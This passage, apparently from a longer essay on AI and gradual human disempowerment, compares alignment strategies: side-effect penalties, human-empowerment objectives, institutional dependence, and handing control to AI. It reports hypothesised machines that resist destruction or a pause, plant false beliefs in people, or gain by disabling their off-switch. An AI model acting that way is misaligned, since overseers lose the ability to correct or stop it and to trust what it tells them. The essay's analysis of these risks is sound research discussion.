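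Every owner would rather have the old arrangement back, even though every assistant did exactly what its owner asked. Correcting the assistants doesn't help, because each owner can correct only her own, and if she alone rehired her staff, her earnings would fall from 70 to 55. The owners need an agreement or a law that binds all of them. Obedient AI could help them write one, but it could also help each owner find the loopholes.

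An assistant can also harm other people more directly. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated small grid worlds in which an assistant helped one person while a bystander shared the space. In between 27 and 96 percent of the generated worlds, the bystander ended up with less ability to affect what happened. The result depended strongly on the assistant's objective and abilities, not just on the layout. These simulations can't establish how often this happens in real offices, but they show that a well-meaning assistant can disempower a bystander.

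Obedience helps the contented descendants even less, because their assistants would just find them better games. Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants could occasionally check in with users and prompt them to reflect. That might help someone who started playing at 20 and remembers what she used to care about, but her great-grandchildren would probably answer that everything was fine.

### Systems that act on values they reach by reflection

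For someone who judges a world by how well its inhabitants live, keeping people in charge is worthwhile only if they will use their power well. The alternative is to build AI systems that work out what is good and act on it. Bentham's Bulldog wants these systems to have stable aims that change only for good reasons. If there were no moral truths to find, they would act like a parliament in which each view's share of the seats matches the share of humanity that would reach it after reflection.

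This handover might happen gradually, without one dramatic decision. If societies gave conscious digital minds the vote, and those minds became far more numerous than humans, they would eventually make nearly all the decisions, much as each generation takes over from the last. People who object only to unchosen drift could accept this if everyone understood what extending the vote would lead to. People who object to any loss of control would see it as another version of the caretaker world, with more thoughtful caretakers.

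One compromise is to let AI systems decide but give people a veto. Bentham's Bulldog compares this to letting a beginner veto the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves. People have already made the moral changes they found easy, so the remaining ones are those they are most likely to block. For example, if AI systems recommended drastic action to reduce wild animal suffering, most people would probably ignore them.

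However, everyone agrees what counts as winning at chess, and nobody doubts that Carlsen is trying to win. A veto is most useful against an adviser who may have the wrong aims, and people could reasonably give up some good moves for that protection. The harder problem is that they might not be able to tell a brilliant move from one that works against them.

### Systems that avoid changing the world

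Another approach, which researchers developed mainly around 2018 to 2020, tries to limit the damage that a machine with a faulty goal can do. The machine loses points for side effects, so it has a reason to finish its task without disturbing much else. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the general form as:

total reward = reward for the task − β × distance from a comparison world

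β sets the size of the penalty for side effects. A robot making an omelette should still break eggs, because the reward for the omelette is larger than the penalty. A robot crossing a room should walk around a vase, because breaking it would save only a moment.

The designer has to choose how to measure the distance. One simple measure is whether the machine could get back to the comparison world. But a broken vase can't be restored, so smashing one vase gets the same maximum penalty as smashing a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which measures how much harder it has become to reach each state of the world, averaged over all possible states.

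Suppose a room holds ten vases, each either whole or broken, and nobody can mend them. There are 1,024 possible arrangements, and a robot that has broken nothing can still reach all of them. If it breaks one vase, it can no longer reach half the arrangements, and the penalty is 0.5. If it breaks all ten, it can reach only one, and the penalty is 0.999.

The designer must also choose the comparison world, and both obvious choices lead to odd behaviour. If the designer chooses the world as it was when the machine started, the machine will try to stop people from changing anything permanently. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. A robot that is only passing through takes the dish off the belt, because eating the sushi can't be undone.

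If the comparison is instead with a world in which the machine never acted, the machine may undo its own good work. A robot that earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt will collect the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken without the robot. To avoid both problems, Krakovna and colleagues compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, and forecast the later effects of both.

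Turner and colleagues measured the distance by what the machine could still achieve. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the machine a set of side goals and penalises any change in how well it could pursue them:

penalty = sum over side goals of |value attainable after acting − value attainable after doing nothing|

In an invented example with three side goals, a robot could score 10, 6 and 4 if it did nothing, but only 10, 2 and 0 after pushing a crate into a corner where the crate gets stuck. The penalty is 0 + 4 + 4 = 8, which the method divides by the original total of 20 to get 0.4. In their small test worlds, Turner and colleagues chose the side goals at random, and five were enough to produce careful behaviour. Many goals depend on the same things, so protecting a few tends to protect others, including the goal the designers should have written.

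The penalty covers gains as well as losses because a machine that people are about to switch off could achieve far more by disabling the switch, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply to that gain. The simplest version of the method still failed the off-switch test because it looked only one step ahead. In a worked illustration, its penalty for disabling the switch would be 1 point, while a comparison with actually being off would give a penalty of 250 at the settings Turner and colleagues used.

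Later work found more difficulties. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) proposed rewarding machines for staying able to complete possible future tasks, and showed that the basic version of this reward gives them a reason to interfere with people, for instance by taking away their food. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) listed problems with comparing a machine's actions to doing nothing. Doing nothing can be unsafe, for example when the machine is driving a car, and in a chaotic world even tiny actions can have large effects. Still, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) returns to attainable utility preservation as a way to supervise AI systems.

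How a machine responds to slow drift depends largely on which world it uses for comparison. A machine that compares everything with the world as it started will try to keep it that way. This suits people who think that drift away from present preferences is bad in itself, but the machine will also preserve the starting world's injustices. A machine that compares the results of its actions with what would happen if it did nothing has no reason to stop drift, and may be penalized for helping people stop it.

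A limit on each machine also does little about the combined effect of a million machines that each change the world slightly. Both measures track what the machine can still do, so they would show no loss if a robot locked a door and had the only key, even though everyone else would be shut out.

### Systems that widen people's options

More recent work measures people's options instead. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) design a machine to increase human power, by which they mean people's ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. The machine needs only a model of how the world works and of how people would behave if they had various goals. It doesn't infer what anyone actually wants.

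For each goal a person might have, the machine estimates C, roughly the chance that she would achieve it, with a discount for delay. It then combines these estimates:

a person's power = log₂ (sum of C² over her possible goals)

Someone who can bring about any one of four outcomes for certain has a power of log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If each attempt would succeed only half the time, the squared probabilities sum to 4 × 0.25 = 1, and her power is log₂ 1, or 0 bits. Reliable options therefore count for much more than unlikely ones.

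More options are not always better, because people make mistakes when they have too many to choose from. With Heitzig and Potham's preferred settings and their model of human error, the machine would offer about 18 options to someone who, given two, picks the one she wants 95 percent of the time. It would also ask her to confirm some orders, in case she gave them by mistake.

The machine then combines everyone's power in a way that gives most weight to the people who have least:

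power of the group = −log₂ (sum over people of 2^(−ξ × each person's power))

The larger the parameter ξ, the more the machine protects the people with the least power. With ξ = 10, it would not take away one person's last choice between two options even to give 1,023 others unlimited power. This helps protect bystanders, who count as much as the user does.

This approach should appeal to someone who thinks only the loss of control is bad, and it doesn't require deciding whose preferences drift is measured against. It might even help the contented descendants. If they could no longer follow a long argument, they would have less power, so the machine would have a reason to teach them, though they would still be free to go back to their games.

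*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies a related idea to language models. Its agents complete the obvious and general parts of a task without first learning the user's preferences. Heitzig and Potham's machine is still theoretical. They derive its behaviour from small models and plan to develop methods for larger ones.

Heitzig and Potham predict some behaviour that would worry a republican. The machine would usually let people pause it but not destroy it, because destroying it would permanently deprive them of its help. If people depended on it heavily, it might refuse even a pause. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if this would help them cooperate. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the machine plan for the possibility that it will break down or turn harmful, which would give it a reason to make people less dependent on it.

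The formula also gives bad results for births. With ξ = 1, one person with a power of 1 bit gives the group a score of 1, while two such people give it a score of 0. Adding anyone whose power is limited lowers the total, so a machine that followed the formula literally would have some reason to prefer fewer people. Heitzig and Potham expect problems at large scales about population and about who counts as human. If the strange heirs didn't count as human, the machine would give their options no value.

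### Institutions that go on needing people

The four approaches above all change AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues also propose changing the conditions in which people use them, so that economies and governments continue to depend on people. Laws could require that people make critical decisions and restrict what AI systems own. A tax on AI-generated income could pay for human work in important sectors. Social norms could discourage people from relying on AI systems that are accountable to no one.

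Keeping institutions dependent on people, for example by taxing machine labor, appeals to those who want to keep control. It may also suit those who think drift is bad in itself, since an institution that needs people must keep supplying much of what they want. But the cost rises as machines improve. If a clinic with human staff spends 100 on each patient and a clinic with machines spends 60, a tax of 40 per patient on the second clinic makes their costs equal. If the machine clinic's spending falls to 20, the tax has to rise to 80. Patients would then be paying five times what their treatment needs to cost, and both clinics and politicians would have a strong reason to look for a way around the law.

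Kulveit and colleagues accept that limits on AI influence would mostly be stopgaps. Countries that imposed them could fall behind those that didn't, and people might then have the least influence in the most powerful economies. The limits also have a deeper weakness, because they depend on a political decision. Kings needed soldiers whether or not they liked it, but a government that needs people only because the law requires it can change the law. The protection therefore lasts only as long as people still have the political power it is supposed to protect.

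They also suggest strengthening people directly, for instance with AI delegates that represent a person's interests and can keep up with faster systems. They doubt that more democracy would be enough by itself, because a direct democracy would follow public opinion more closely, so it would be more exposed if AI had already distorted that opinion.

| Strategy | Who has most reason to favour it | The imagined world it handles worst |
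|---|---|---|
| Follow users and accept correction | People who think only the loss of control is bad, if users can also act together | The contented descendants, who would ask for more games |
| Act on values reached by reflection | People who judge a world by how well its inhabitants live, or who accept any drift that people choose | The caretaker world, which it could easily become |
| Avoid changing the world | People who think drift is bad in itself, if the comparison is with the world as it started | The empty economy, if the world is already heading there |
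| Widen people's options | People who think only the loss of control is bad | The strange heirs, whose options may not count |
| Keep institutions dependent on people | People who want to keep control, and many who think drift is bad in itself | The contented descendants, who already hold all the power |

### How much control has to matter

Most people care about both who decides and what happens, so they have to weigh one against the other. In an example with invented numbers, the chance of a good world is 50 percent if people keep control and 70 percent if they hand it over to reflective AI systems. A good outcome and keeping control are each worth 1, while a bad outcome and losing control are each worth 0.

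If only the outcome counts, handing over wins by 0.7 to 0.5. If only control counts, keeping it wins by 1 to 0. To combine them, let w be the weight on control, between 0 and 1, and give the outcome the rest:

keep control: 0.5 × (1 − w) + 1 × w = 0.5 + 0.5w

hand over: 0.7 × (1 − w) + 0 × w = 0.7 − 0.7w

The two options are equal when 1.2w = 0.2, or w = 1/6. Someone who puts more than a sixth of the weight on control should keep it, even though handing it over is more likely to turn out well.

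Suppose that 10 of the 30 bad outcomes in every 100 cases of handing over control are worlds of the strange heirs. Someone who thinks the heirs' world is good should raise handing over's chance of success from 70 to 80 percent. The weight on control at which the ranking flips then rises from 1/6 to 3/13, or about 0.23, so control has to matter more to justify keeping it. But people who keep control might also have strange descendants. If such descendants account for 10 of the 50 bad outcomes there, keeping control's chance of success rises from 50 to 60 percent, and the ranking flips at 1/6 again.

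This happens because only the gap between the two chances matters. If handing over is better by a gap g, the ranking flips at:

w = g / (1 + g)

Liking the strange heirs is therefore a reason to hand over control only if doing so makes them more likely. Even if handing over control guaranteed a good world and keeping it guaranteed a bad one, g would be 1 and the ranking would flip when control had half the weight. Anyone who gives control more than half the weight would therefore keep it however bad the resulting world, which few people would accept if that world meant, say, endless misery.

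The sum gives control the same value in a good world and a bad one, and Kagan's objection to adding up factors applies here. Perhaps control is valuable only when people do something good with it. Then a good world is worth 1 with human control and 1 − w without it, and a bad world is worth 0 either way. Keeping control scores 0.5 and handing it over scores 0.7 × (1 − w), so keeping control is better only if w is above 2/7, or about 0.29. On this view, people need to care more about control than the sum requires before they should keep it, because control has no value in the half of cases where they use it badly.

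### Keeping options open

The example treats the decision as final, but people who keep control can still hand it over later, after they have thought about which successor to choose. Once they hand it over, they can't be sure of getting it back. Economists call the benefit of being able to decide later option value. Paul Christiano relied on this argument when he preferred aligned AI even to an unaligned system that would probably be a good successor.

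The same invented numbers give a sense of how large it could be. Suppose the 70 percent is the chance that the AI systems have good values, and that twenty years of study would settle whether they do. If they do, people hand over and get a good world. If they don't, people keep control and have a 50 percent chance of one:

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85

Waiting raises the chance of a good world from 70 to 85 percent, so even someone who cares only about the outcome, and not about control for its own sake, should wait. Waiting should also appeal to people who don't yet know which answer about drift is right, since they could use the twenty years to think about it.

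The calculation assumes that nothing goes wrong in the meantime. If competition continues during those twenty years, people may lose the ability to decide, or come to want something else. Suppose the chance of this is d, and that nothing good follows if it happens. Waiting is then worth 0.85 × (1 − d), which is less than 0.7 if d is above about 18 percent. People who want to wait therefore also need to slow the drift.

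Having an option doesn't mean people will use it well. The contented descendants have had the option of changing their world for generations. Bentham's Bulldog makes a similar point about people today, who seldom study moral questions carefully. If they stayed in charge, they might make their errors permanent, for instance by building lasting institutions that treat digital minds as property. An ancient society that consulted a wise AI system would probably have avoided some, but not all, of its worst mistakes.

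He also questions why it should be safer to start with humans in power than with AI systems that might later give power back. The answer depends on which side is more likely to give it up. Humans have sometimes kept harmful institutions going for centuries, but they have also given up empires and extended the vote, often under pressure. Nobody has seen a superintelligent system give up power, and people might have no way to pressure one.

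### Postponing what people cannot undo

People could let most decisions go ahead and delay only the irreversible ones, such as claiming distant galaxies or adopting a constitution that nobody can amend. This is less demanding than keeping every option open. The factory could go on automating its paint shop, but no one could permanently give power to its machines. Bentham's Bulldog similarly suggests that an early handover should include a legal process, like a constitutional convention, that would let humans take power back.

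This proposal gives people time to choose a direction, if they object to unchosen drift, or to find moral mistakes, if they fear those. It also helps people who care only about control, provided the process for taking power back would still work. Sparrow's objection applies here because a legal right to dismiss a superintelligence gives people little control if nobody could enforce it.

Drift makes it hard to tell which choices to postpone. Imagine a town whose water supply runs on AI. The town could manage without the AI by relying on engineers who know the pipes, valves that people can turn by hand, or a contract with the next town. The engineers retire, then a new pumping station replaces the valves, then the contract lapses. Each change looks harmless when it happens, because the town can still hire, rebuild or sign again. After the third change, the town can't switch the AI off for even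 a day.

*From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) proposes research on which changes to a growing group of AI agents take away a supervisor's ability to step in. Studies should distinguish growth that removes one way of intervening from growth that removes all of them, and from cases where the evidence can't show which has happened. They should also compare ways of managing the same growth, such as fixed checks before certain actions, regular reviews of who still has control, and explicit handovers of responsibility. Shutting everything down would meet any limit on risk but provide no service, so it is not a solution for a town that needs water.

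Postponing a decision can also cause the kind of irreversible harm it is supposed to prevent. If a society waits a century to decide whether machines can suffer, machines may suffer throughout that century, and nobody can undo that afterwards.

### Dividing space

Bentham's Bulldog proposes a bargain in which humans would govern the solar system, with a large share of resources, and morally reflective AI systems would decide how to use the rest of the universe. Most people's wishes concern what happens near home and within a few generations, while people who want as much good as possible care mainly about the enormous resources farther away, so both groups could get most of what they want.

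The second group would give up very little. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that about 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so people could keep the whole Milky Way and leave more than 99.99999999 percent of those galaxies. People who only want humanity to last could also accept the bargain.

This plan would not satisfy people who think drift is bad in itself, because distance wouldn't make the drift less bad and nearly the whole universe could become alien to us. People might also be horrified by what the AI systems built far away. Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of the vast, barely happy population in Parfit's repugnant conclusion. Someone who found that world terrible might not feel better about it because it was a million light years away.

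Problems would also remain near home, since a large population of digital minds could live in the solar system and humans might mistreat them. Bentham's Bulldog accepts the risk of serious moral errors nearby to avoid them elsewhere, but the victims would have no reason to accept it. The values of people on Earth would also keep drifting unless the treaty locked them in, which would lock in any mistakes too.

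The bargain also needs someone to enforce it. After a few thousand years, the powers in distant space could be billions of times richer than the solar system, and humans would keep their territory only if those powers chose to respect it. The AI systems would face a similar danger. If settlers who cared only about growth reached the distant galaxies first, they would take the resources there, regardless of what the treaty had reserved them for.
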